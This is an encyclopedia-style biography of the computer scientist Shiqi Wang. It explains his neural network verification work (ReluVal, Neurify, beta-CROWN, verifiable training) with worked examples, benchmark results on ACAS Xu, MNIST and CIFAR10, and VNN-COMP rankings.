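# Shiqi Wang: neural network verification at Columbia and code models in industry

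## Education, collaborators and the problem of proving a network safe

Shiqi Wang is a computer scientist best known for work in neural network verification, the field that tries to prove mathematically how a neural network behaves on every input in some set. As a doctoral student at Columbia University, Wang co-developed three programs that produce such proofs: ReluVal, Neurify and beta-CROWN. The beta-CROWN method then became a core part of a larger program, alpha-beta-CROWN. According to Suman Jana, Wang's doctoral adviser, that program won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which compares verifiers on common benchmarks, every year from 2021 to 2025. Wang is one of several main contributors to alpha-beta-CROWN. Huan Zhang leads its development, according to a profile in *Community Perspective* by the research funder Schmidt Sciences. In 2022 Wang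 moved to industry to work on language models that generate code from a prompt, first at Amazon's AWS AI Labs and later at Meta.

### From Shanghai to Columbia

Wang received a B.Eng. from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2017. The undergraduate papers on Wang's homepage are about security, mostly of RFID tags, the radio chips in access cards and shop labels. Wang started working on neural networks at Columbia, where Jana's group tests and verifies networks as it does other programs. Wang spent three summers in company laboratories, at Baidu's Security X-Lab in Sunnyvale in 2019, with IBM Research's cyber security team in Yorktown Heights in 2020, and with Microsoft's Applied Science Group in Redmond in 2021. At least two of these connections continued after the summer. Baidu's lab built the Columbia group's interval analysis library into its own robustness toolbox, and four IBM researchers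 became Wang's co-authors on a training method.

Wang completed the doctorate in 2022 with a thesis on verifying networks by splitting the problem into cases. A list dated April 4 in Columbia University's *Dissertations* (2022) includes the thesis among those defended, with Baishakhi Ray and Junfeng Yang as sponsors, although Wang names Jana as adviser.

Wang, Kexin Pei, Justin Whitehouse, Yang and Jana all worked at Columbia when they presented ReluVal in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018). The same five wrote the Neurify paper that year.

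From 2020 Wang and Jana also worked with people at other universities, including Huan Zhang, who had already published a fast bounding method called CROWN. Their first joint paper was *Fast and Complete* by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020). Kaidi Xu and Xue Lin were then at Northeastern University, and Zhang, Yihan Wang and Cho-Jui Hsieh were at the University of California, Los Angeles. By the time of *Beta-CROWN* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), Zhang had moved to Carnegie Mellon University, and Zico Kolter, also there, had joined the group. Wang, Zhang and Xu marked themselves as equal contributors to that paper, so the order of names is little guide to who did what. The VNN-COMP (2021) award certificate names nine people, starting with the same three.

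### What there is to prove

The neural networks these groups study turn one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant. It then applies ReLU, the function max(0, z), to the result z, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values and the outputs are scores, one per label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score.

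A network's correct answers on familiar inputs don't guarantee correct answers on slightly different ones. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. In an image, the change can be too small for a person to see. Wang, Pei and colleagues sketch a case with higher stakes, in which an aircraft's network should advise a left turn but advises a right one when an intruder approaches at certain angles. An attacker who knew those angles could deliberately approach at them.

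A robustness property is the claim that the network misclassifies no input near a given one. Take an input x₀ that the network classifies correctly, and a small number ε. The input set C contains every x whose features each lie within ε of their values in x₀, so C is a box centred on x₀. Let f(x) be the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label. If f(x) > 0 for every x in C, the network never chooses that rival in the box. With ten labels, there are nine rivals to rule out. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) show that adding a few layers to the end of the network can reduce any AND/OR combination of linear inequalities on its outputs to the same question of whether one number stays positive. The sides of the box can also differ in length. In ReluVal's setting, each feature has its own range, so an intruder's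 speed, for example, may lie anywhere between 0 and 500 miles per hour.

Testing cannot prove a network safe. The input space is effectively infinite, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, and a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on other inputs. Even for a network with only five inputs, testing 100 values of each would take ten billion runs and leave the values in between unchecked. Bunel and colleagues quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A single bad input is enough to refute a safety property, which is why many verifiers look for counterexamples as well as proofs.

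Algebra can cover infinitely many points at once, and ReLU makes this possible but computationally demanding. If every neuron is known to be on (its input is positive) or off, each ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so the whole network becomes a single linear function. Minimizing that function over the part of the box where this on/off pattern occurs is a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which general-purpose solvers handle routinely. But a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for three hundred.

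Many neurons never switch within the box. Suppose a verifier has shown that a neuron's input always lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. If l is at least zero, the neuron is always on, and if u is at most zero, it is always off. The neuron is unstable only when l is negative and u is positive, and only unstable neurons multiply the number of possible on/off patterns. A bigger ε widens the limits and so tends to make more neurons unstable, which is one reason large boxes are much harder to verify than small ones.

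The problem stays hard in the worst case whatever the method. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved it NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem of logic, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which names three yes/no variables or their negations and demands that at least one of the three be true. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and one ReLU can evaluate a clause:

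y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The y for each clause is 1 if any of its three q's is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the y's, and a formula with n clauses has a solution exactly when that sum can reach n. Real inputs may take values between 0 and 1, so the proof adds neurons that force each input close to 0 or 1. A verifier that took only polynomial time on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT formula in polynomial time, which no known algorithm does. Practical verifiers rely on the assumption that the networks people build are easier to verify than these.

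### Sound, complete, and branch and bound

A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. Many fast methods are sound but incomplete. They compute a guaranteed lower limit on f over the box, and if that limit is above zero, the property holds. If the limit is below zero, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may still be above zero.

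Branch and bound can turn an incomplete method of this kind into a complete verifier, by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. Bunel and colleagues use a toy network that is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons:

a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

The output is y = −a − b, and the task is to prove that y > −5. The approach that takes the least computation is bound propagation, which passes guaranteed limits through the layers. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so a lies between 0 and 4. So does b, which means y is at least −8. This bound is correct but too low to prove that y > −5. The real minimum is −4, because a and b can never both be positive, but computing limits for each neuron separately doesn't account for this.

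The verifier therefore splits on the first neuron. In one case it adds the split constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The input of b then cannot be positive, so b = 0 and y is at least −4. In the other case x₁ + x₂ < 0, so a = 0, b is at most 4, and y is again at least −4. Both lower bounds are above −5 and the two cases cover the whole box, which completes the proof. On a larger network, the bounds for some cases would still be too low. The verifier would split those cases again on another unstable neuron, and continue until it had proved every case or found a counterexample.

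The first case in this proof worked only because the constraint on a also determined b. A bounding method that ignores the constraint allows b to be as large as 4 and gives −8 again. Xu and colleagues pointed out that a verifier with this weakness may be incomplete even after checking every case, because it cannot recognise cases whose constraints contradict each other. Linear-program solvers account for the constraints but are slow, and much of the work on beta-CROWN went into doing this without such a solver.

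### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

When Wang finished the B.Eng. in 2017, the leading tool was Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues had built at Stanford. Earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The user gives it constraints that describe the network, the input set and a violation of the property to be proved. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

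Reluplex builds on the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, which keeps a trial value for each variable and repairs, one at a time, the values that fall outside their limits. ReLU is not linear, so Reluplex gives each ReLU neuron separate variables for its input and output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. The solver first repairs any values outside their limits. Then it picks a neuron whose output variable is not max(0, input) and changes one of the two variables to fit, which may break something elsewhere and require another repair. It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing it five times. Limits also tighten during the search, and a tighter limit can show that a neuron is stable. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others.

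Their test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had been using a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes to turn sensor readings into advice. Because that much memory was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, they explored replacing the table with neural networks, which need less than 3 megabytes. The prototype has 45 networks, and the system selects one based on the time until loss of vertical separation and the previous advisory. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, 300 ReLUs in all, and five outputs, which score "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side. The system chooses the option with the lowest score. An earlier certification method had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters,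 which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to show that a continuous function has no faults.

The first test compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three and ran out of time whenever a query needed case-splitting. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSAT solved two each, while CVC4 and Z3 solved none.

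Ten properties about flight were a harder test. Two of them require that a network never report "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. Reluplex proved both on 42 networks, taking about eight hours of computing for one and three and a half for the other. Another property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, which took four and a half days and 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. It also timed out on the property that one network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large. One search found a real fault, an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already given some indication of this discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

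The time needed to prove robustness rose rapidly as the box grew. For one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds at ε = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at ε = 0.1. For another, it found an adversarial example at ε = 0.05 and proved that there were none at ε = 0.025.

The Reluplex procedure is sound and complete in theory, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic, which introduces rounding errors, because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. The program checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

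*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the solver's algorithm to convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. The solver's test problem, the ACAS Xu networks, is still a standard exercise, for instance in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a tutorial for the company's 2026 software. In 2017, though, the solver took days on networks with only five inputs and 300 neurons. Wang, Pei and colleagues attributed the slowness to the solver itself and built ReluVal to work without one.

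## ReluVal, Neurify and verifiable training, 2018 to 2021

ReluVal avoids the need for a solver by using interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1 and b lies between 2 and 3, then b − a lies between 1 and 3. Passing a range for each input through a network this way is the simplest form of bound propagation. It is fast and sound, but its ranges are often far too wide to prove anything.

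### Symbolic intervals in ReluVal

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy network that steers an aircraft. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, which lies between 4 and 6, and the intruder's angle of approach y, which lies between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is a steering angle:

output = (2x + 3y) − (x + y)

The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 20. Plain interval arithmetic gives a range of 11 to 27 for 2x + 3y and 5 to 11 for x + y, so the output range is 11 − 11 = 0 to 27 − 5 = 22, which is too wide to prove the property. The range is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on the same inputs. An output of 22 is impossible because 2x + 3y equals 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, while x + y equals 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1.

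ReluVal therefore passes formulas through the network and substitutes numbers as late as possible. For each neuron it keeps a symbolic interval, a pair of linear formulas in the network's inputs for the neuron's lower and upper limits. In the example, both sums are positive everywhere in the box, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the output simplifies to x + 2y. Its range is 6 to 16, which proves the property in a single pass. Where a weight is negative, ReluVal swaps the two formulas, since the upper limit of −3a comes from the lower limit of a.

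Unstable neurons are harder because no single linear formula describes their output. ReluVal sets the lower limit of such a neuron to zero. If the upper formula can also go negative somewhere in the box, ReluVal replaces it with its largest value there. Both limits are then plain numbers that don't show how the neuron depends on the inputs, so the overestimation returns in later layers.

ReluVal uses branch and bound as the remedy, splitting the input box into smaller boxes. In the toy network this works even with plain intervals. They give an output between 2 and 16 for y between 1 and 3, and between 6 and 20 for y between 3 and 5, so the output over the whole box lies between 2 and 20, which is just tight enough. Wang and colleagues prove that splitting can make the bounds as tight as one likes. If each input range is cut into N equal parts, the overestimation is at most 2Lw/N, where w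 is the width of the original box and L is a constant that limits how fast the network's bounds widen as the box does.

ReluVal decides which input to split by calculating limits on the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. It works backwards from the output and counts a neuron's slope as 1 if the neuron is always on, 0 if it is always off, and anything between 0 and 1 if it is unstable. An input's influence is its largest possible gradient multiplied by the width of its range, and ReluVal halves the range of the input with the most influence. In the toy network, x has gradient 1 and width 2, so its influence is 2, while y has gradient 2 and width 4, so its influence is 8 and ReluVal would split y. If the gradient shows that the output only rises, or only falls, as an input grows, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range. Splitting by influence cut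 running time by up to 96% compared with splitting the inputs in a fixed order.

ReluVal also runs the network on the midpoint of each box that it cannot prove safe, and reports a counterexample if that point violates the property. Users can let it continue searching to map where the violations lie. In one test, an ACAS Xu network was supposed to advise a strong right turn at any distance between 400 and 10,000, with the other inputs fixed. ReluVal cut this range into 262,144 pieces, proved 163,915 of them safe, and located the violations at distances above 6,402.

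Computers store numbers with limited precision, and rounding could make a computed range too narrow. Suppose a neuron's output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002, and the computer keeps seven decimal places. Both limits become 0, and multiplying them by a weight of 1,000 still gives 0, although the correct range is 0.00001 to 0.00002. ReluVal uses outward rounding, always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, so the computed range still contains the true one. Rounding errors in Reluplex had already produced false adversarial examples for two networks, so Wang and colleagues left those networks out of one comparison. Such errors are also a security risk, because Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* how to search systematically for inputs that disprove a verifier's robustness claims.

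### ReluVal's results

The main test used the ACAS Xu networks and 15 properties, ten from the Reluplex paper and five new ones. ReluVal finished on all 15, while Reluplex timed out on four. For one of those four, the property about a distant, much slower intruder, Reluplex had no result after more than five days of computing, while ReluVal took about four hours for all 45 networks.

Wang and colleagues put the average speedup at 200 times, but the individual figures vary widely. One of the new properties took Reluplex 43 minutes and ReluVal a tenth of a second, a speedup of 24,580 times. Another property, which they checked on 34 networks, took Reluplex 34 hours and ReluVal 33. The median speedup over the 15 properties is 107 times. If each Reluplex timeout counts as the time it had used, total computing time fell by a factor of only about 8.5, because the 33-hour property accounts for two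 thirds of ReluVal's total. ReluVal also benefits from parallel hardware, because the smaller boxes are independent and can be checked on different processor cores at once, which is hard to do with a solver such as Reluplex.

As a first test on images, Wang and colleagues ran ReluVal on a network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and two hidden layers of 512 neurons. When each pixel could change by up to 1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images safe. With changes of up to 2, it proved 721 safe. For larger changes, the share fell rapidly towards zero and timeouts became more common.

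### Why Neurify splits neurons

Splitting inputs suits ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. In an image, a single pixel usually has little influence, so halving its range barely tightens the output bounds. Halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image once would create 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. In *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) presented Neurify as the successor to ReluVal. Neurify loses less information at unstable neurons, and when the bounds are still too wide, it splits on neurons instead of inputs.

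Take a neuron whose input z lies between −2 and 4. ReluVal keeps only the fact that the output lies between 0 and 4. Neurify uses symbolic linear relaxation, which encloses the ReLU function between two sloped lines. For a neuron with limits l and u, both lines have slope u/(u − l), which here is 4/6, or 2/3:

lower line: (2/3)z

upper line: (2/3)(z + 2)

The true output is max(0, z). The upper line is exact at z = −2 and z = 4 and has its largest error at z = 0, where it gives 4/3 instead of 0. The lower line is exact at z = 0 and is too low by 4/3 at both ends. In general, the maximum error of each line is −lu/(u − l). No other upper or lower line can have a smaller maximum error. Any upper line must be at least 0 at z = −2 and at least 4 at z = 4, so at z = 0, a third of the way between them, it must be at least 4/3.

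The lines also preserve the connection to the inputs, because z is itself a formula in them. Suppose a network adds a second neuron, max(0, z + 2), which is always on, and outputs

(z + 2) − max(0, z)

The true range of this output is 0 to 2. ReluVal subtracts something between 0 and 4 from z + 2 and gets −4 to 6. Neurify subtracts its two lines, giving a lower limit of (z + 2)/3 and an upper limit of z/3 + 2, so its range is 0 to 10/3. Neurify would prove at once that the output never falls below −1, whereas ReluVal would have to split.

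Liu and colleagues point out that Neurify's set of possible outputs for a neuron does not always fit inside ReluVal's, because Neurify's lower line can fall below zero and a ReLU's output cannot. At z = −2, for example, the line gives −4/3. In practice, the sloped lines help far more than they hurt. On three MNIST networks, they cut the average width of the output range by more than half compared with plain intervals.

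If the bounds still fail to prove the property, Neurify splits on the unstable neuron whose input has the most influence on the output, and that neuron then needs no relaxation. For each resulting case, a linear-program solver uses the new bounds, the input limits and the split constraint to check whether any point could violate the property. If the solver finds such a point, Neurify runs the real network on it to check whether it is a genuine counterexample. If the point exists only because the bounds are loose, Neurify splits another neuron.

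The number of cases now depends on unstable neurons rather than inputs. Wang and colleagues showed the benefit on Android malware classifiers with 545,334 inputs each. They tested whether an attacker could disguise malware as a harmless app by adding permissions to it. Neurify settled 479 of 500 queries within an hour each for a network with 100 ReLUs, and 324 for one with 400 ReLUs. It is unclear how many of these answers were proofs, because two tables in the paper give the same counts with the labels "safe" and "violated" swapped.

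### How far Neurify reached

Wang and colleagues report that Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal on the 15 ACAS Xu properties, although the ratios they list average closer to 16. The property that had taken ReluVal four hours took Neurify less than eight minutes, and the one that had taken 33 hours took four and a half. Neurify was slower on only one property, taking 0.13 seconds where ReluVal had taken 0.104, which left little room for improvement.

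Splitting on neurons greatly reduced timeouts on a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the image. With pixel changes of up to 5, the relaxation alone timed out on 58 of 100 images, and adding neuron splits reduced this to 12. Neurify proved 86 of the images safe. With changes of up to 10, it proved only one safe and timed out on 90.

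The largest network in the tests was DAVE, a convolutional network with 10,276 ReLUs that turns a camera image into a steering angle for a car. According to Wang and colleagues, no earlier tool had formally analysed a network like it. They counted an image as safe if no allowed change could move the steering angle by 30 degrees or more, and gave Neurify an hour for each of ten images. When each colour value could change by up to 1, Neurify proved five images safe and timed out on the other five. With changes of up to 2, it proved one image safe and found counterexamples for two. With changes of up to 5, it proved none safe and found counterexamples for seven, and with changes of up to 8, it found counterexamples for all ten.

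Proofs were easier for brightness changes, which shift all pixels together. Only one quantity varies, so splitting its range works well. Neurify proved all ten images safe for brightness changes of up to 10. Ten images are too few to conclude much from about DAVE in general, but at the larger pixel changes the main obstacle to a proof was that the network gave wrong answers, which a better verifier cannot fix.

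### Training networks that are easier to verify

Verifiable training makes robustness part of what a network learns. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Verifiable training adds a second loss, computed from guaranteed bounds on the lowest score the correct label could get anywhere in the box around a training image and the highest scores the other labels could get. Reducing this loss favours networks that are robust and whose robustness is easy to prove.

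Verifiable training is computationally demanding because the program has to compute bounds for every training image repeatedly. *MixTrain* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image network with about 32,000 hidden neurons, for which verifiable training can require 300 gigabytes of memory, compared with 7 megabytes for ordinary training. MixTrain computes bounds for only a random sample of the images. Sampling 1,000 of 50,000 images reduces the work of computing bounds to 2%. MixTrain also adjusts the balance between the two losses during training, giving more weight to robustness while accuracy is above a target and less when accuracy falls below it.

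Wang and colleagues tested MixTrain on ImageNet-200, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. They measured verified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. After 12 hours of training, MixTrain reached 19.4%, compared with 5.1% for the best earlier method and zero for ordinary training. The added robustness reduced accuracy on unaltered images, from 36.2% with ordinary training to 26.2% with MixTrain.

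Adversarial training takes less computation than verifiable training. It trains a network on adversarial examples found by a known attack, but gives no guarantee against other attacks. The MixTrain paper demonstrates this weakness with an attack that uses the slope of the symbolic bounds over a small region to choose a starting point for a standard gradient-based search. Against one adversarially trained digit network, the attack succeeded on 56.2% of images, compared with 39.2% for the standard search alone. Wang's homepage lists MixTrain without a conference or journal, but the attack became a separate paper at a 2019 workshop.

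Verifiable training usually demands the same robustness between every pair of classes. In *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity* (2020), Wang, Eykholt and colleagues argue that this lowers accuracy for the sake of distinctions that are hard to make and often matter less. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, a verifiably trained network mistook dogs for cats 33.53% of the time, but for cars only 7.48%. Their method groups similar classes automatically and requires strong robustness only between dissimilar groups.

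In the most accurate version, one robust network classifies a picture as an animal or a vehicle, and ordinary networks then identify which animal or vehicle it is. When the guarantee covered pixel changes of up to 8 out of 255, the error rate on unaltered images fell from 57.10% to 26.21%. The share of images for which the method could not guarantee the right group, called the verified error between the two groups, fell from 24.60% to 20.28%. However, this version guarantees nothing within a group, so an attacker could still cause a dog to be classified as a cat. Whether that is acceptable depends on the application. Wang and colleagues note that a car that misreads one speed limit as another is less dangerous than one that mistakes a speed limit for a stop sign.

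All of these guarantees are local, meaning that each covers only inputs close to one known input. That is a serious limitation in security, where new malware may look unlike anything in the test set. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), whose first author is Yizheng Chen, aims instead for global properties, which hold for every possible input. To make such proofs feasible, Chen, Wang and their co-authors built classifiers from sets of logic rules instead of neural networks, and checked them with integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. They trained a classifier of Twitter spam accounts to satisfy five global properties, which lowered its true positive rate by 5.4% and raised its false positive rate by 0.1%. The paper was runner-up for the best paper award at CCS 2021, a leading computer security conference.

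## Beta-CROWN and the alpha-beta-CROWN verifier, from 2020

Neurify still needed a linear programming solver to check each case, because the fast bound propagation methods of the time could not use split constraints. Such solvers are hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of small calculations at once. From 2020, Wang worked with Huan Zhang, Kaidi Xu and others on a way to verify networks without these solvers.

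### CROWN and its adjustable slopes

They started from CROWN, which Zhang and others published in 2018. CROWN propagates bounds backwards, from the output to the inputs. It starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons and replaces each unstable neuron with a line. To bound the output from below, it uses a lower line where the neuron's weight is positive and an upper line where it is negative. The upper line is the same as Neurify's. The lower line is αz, where z is the neuron's input and α can be any number from 0 to 1, because max(0, z) is never less than αz. Since z is a weighted sum of the layer before, CROWN can substitute that sum and repeat until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function that never exceeds f in the box. Its minimum is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range gives the lower value.

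The choice of α can greatly affect the lower bound. Suppose z lies between −2 and 4 and the output is max(0, z) − z/2, whose true minimum is 0. Replacing the ReLU with αz gives (α − 1/2)z. The lower bound is then −2 for α = 0, −1 for α = 1, and −1/3 for Neurify's slope of 2/3. With α = 1/2, the terms cancel and the bound is 0.

CROWN set each α by a rule of thumb. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu and colleagues improved the slopes by gradient ascent, which repeatedly calculates how the bound changes with each α and adjusts the slopes slightly to raise the bound. The same procedure tightens the limits l and u on the hidden neurons, because CROWN computes these by treating each hidden neuron as an output. Everything runs on a GPU, which can bound many cases at once. The program was about 30 times faster than basic branch and bound with a linear-program solver, and up to three times faster than the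 best complete verifiers of the time.

The program by Xu and colleagues still made no use of the split constraints. After splitting a neuron, it replaced max(0, z) with z in one case and with 0 in the other, but it then minimized over the whole box, including points that belonged to the other case. This made the bounds looser than necessary, which led to more splitting. Xu and colleagues had to keep a linear-programming solver as a fallback to rule out contradictory cases and make the method complete.

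### A multiplier for each split

Beta-CROWN builds the split constraints into the function it minimizes. In a small example, whose inputs and split come from Wang and colleagues, x and y both lie between −1 and 1. The verifier has split a neuron whose input is x − y and is working on the case where x − y ≥ 0. Suppose the output in this case is x − 2y + 2 and the verifier must prove it positive. CROWN finds a minimum of −1, at x = −1 and y = 1, so the proof fails. But that point is outside this case, because x − y is −2 there.

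Beta-CROWN subtracts β(x − y) from the output, where the multiplier β is any number that is at least zero:

x − 2y + 2 − β(x − y) = (1 − β)x − (2 − β)y + 2

Wherever the split constraint holds, x − y is zero or positive, so the subtraction can only lower the function or leave it unchanged. Any lower bound on the new function is therefore also a lower bound on the output throughout the case. This is why every valid β is sound. At points outside the case, such as the one that spoiled the proof, the subtraction raises the function. Its minimum over the whole box is

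2 − |1 − β| − |2 − β|

At β = 0 the bound is −1, the same as CROWN's. At β = 1 it is +1, which proves the property. The true minimum for this case is also +1, reached at x = y = 1, so no other β can give a higher bound.

Beta-CROWN finds good multipliers by gradient ascent. Between β = 0 and β = 1, the bound rises by 2 for each unit of β, so the search increases β. It doesn't have to reach the best value, since β = 0.6 already gives a positive bound of 0.2. If the search overshot to β = 3, the bound would be −1 again, which is correct but too low to be useful.

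In a deep network, beta-CROWN adds these terms during the backward pass. When it reaches a layer with split neurons, it subtracts βz for each split constraint z ≥ 0 and adds βz for each constraint z < 0. It then substitutes the previous layer for z, as CROWN does, and continues. Once only the inputs remain, the lower bound for the case is the minimum over the box of

(a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c

Here β is a list of multipliers, one for each split, and x is the list of inputs. Without multipliers, the backward pass would give a and c, while P and q describe how the split neurons depend on the inputs. In the small example, a is (1, −2), c is 2, P is (−1, 1) and q is 0. For a given β, computation grows with network size at the same rate as CROWN's, and Wang and colleagues point out that an existing CROWN program needs only a small change.

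They also prove that beta-CROWN can match a linear-program solver when the limits on the hidden neurons are fixed, because the best α and β then give exactly the linear program's optimum. Beta-CROWN can do better than the linear program, which takes those limits as given, by tightening them during the same search with further sets of α and β. Separate sets for every hidden neuron would be too many to optimize, so neurons in the same layer share them. Gradient ascent may miss the best values in this larger search, but any values it finds still give a sound bound.

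With branch and bound, the method is also complete. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each case, and the best β gives the exact minimum. If the constraints in a case contradict each other, the verifier can raise the lower bound without limit. Suppose the split constraints in the example were x − y − 1 ≥ 0 and y − x ≥ 0, which cannot both hold. With the same multiplier β on both, the terms in x and y cancel, and the lower bound becomes −1 + β. The verifier can raise β until the bound passes zero, and then discard the case.

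### Results on CIFAR10 and MNIST

The main test of complete verification used three CIFAR10 networks, called Base, Wide and Deep. Each network had 100 properties to verify, and each property was that small pixel changes could not make the network prefer one particular wrong label. The time limit was one hour per property. The table gives the average time and the share of timeouts.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
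|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
| Fast and Complete | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| BaDNB | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% |
| Beta-CROWN, BaBSR's splitting rule | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% |
| Beta-CROWN, BaDNB's splitting rule | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

BaBSR is a solver-based verifier from Bunel and colleagues that splits the neuron with the highest estimated benefit. BaDNB, a GPU verifier from the same year as beta-CROWN, tries out several promising neurons before choosing one to split. The rows that use BaBSR's splitting rule show how much of the gain came from faster bounding. On the Base network, BaBSR handled about 0.43 cases per second and beta-CROWN about 2,250. Part of this difference comes from hardware, since BaBSR ran on CPUs. The BaBSR figures come from earlier work.

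The average times also make beta-CROWN look slower than it was on most properties. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the three unsolved properties on the Base network account for 108 seconds of its 118-second average. On all three networks, beta-CROWN solved more than 90% of the properties within ten seconds.

Users can also stop branch and bound early and keep the lowest bound among the remaining cases, which is still sound. Wang and colleagues used this to measure verified accuracy on 200 test images per network. On one MNIST network, with pixel changes of up to 0.3 of the brightness range, beta-CROWN reached 70.5% in about 21 seconds per image. A method based on semidefinite programming, which can give tighter bounds than linear programming, reached 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image. Plain CROWN reached 1%. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 76.5%, so beta-CROWN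 left few images undecided. Its advantage over the semidefinite method was smaller on six CIFAR10 networks, between 1.9 and 13.7 percentage points.

### The shared tool, the dissertation and GCP-CROWN

Alpha-beta-CROWN combines the adjustable slopes with the multipliers, and its winning entry in VNN-COMP 2021 used the same code base as the beta-CROWN paper.

Wang's homepage gives the title of the 2022 dissertation as *Efficient Neural Network Verification Using Branch and Bound*. It covers the line of work from ReluVal and Neurify to alpha-beta-CROWN, as well as the two verifiable training methods, MixTrain and adaptive training. The dissertation's newest verification method tightens the limits on all hidden neurons under the split constraints, again without a linear-program solver.

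Another paper from 2022, on a method called GCP-CROWN, dealt with a weakness that beta-CROWN shares with ordinary linear programs. Both relax each neuron separately, which loses information about how neurons behave together. Take the sum

max(0, x + y) + max(0, x − y)

with x and y between −1 and 1. The upper lines for the two neurons are (x + y)/2 + 1 and (x − y)/2 + 1, which add up to x + 2, so the relaxation allows a sum of 3. The true sum never exceeds 2. Stating this limit as an extra constraint removes impossible combinations without removing any real ones. Such a constraint is a cutting plane, and GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to bound propagation. Zhang, Wang and Xu are listed as equal contributors, as they were for beta-CROWN.

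### VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026

Alpha-beta-CROWN kept winning after Wang moved to industry. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked it first in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ahead of NeuralSAT from George Mason University and PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List. That year's version added Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a case that cannot contain a violation. The developers report that it cut running time by more than half on one set of problems about the stability of neural controllers.

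Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that alpha-beta-CROWN scored 2,344.0 out of 2,400 points in the main track, narrowly ahead of Vibecheck with 2,278.6 and well ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck is a new verifier from Stony Brook University that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One of its techniques is slope optimization in the style of *Fast and Complete*.

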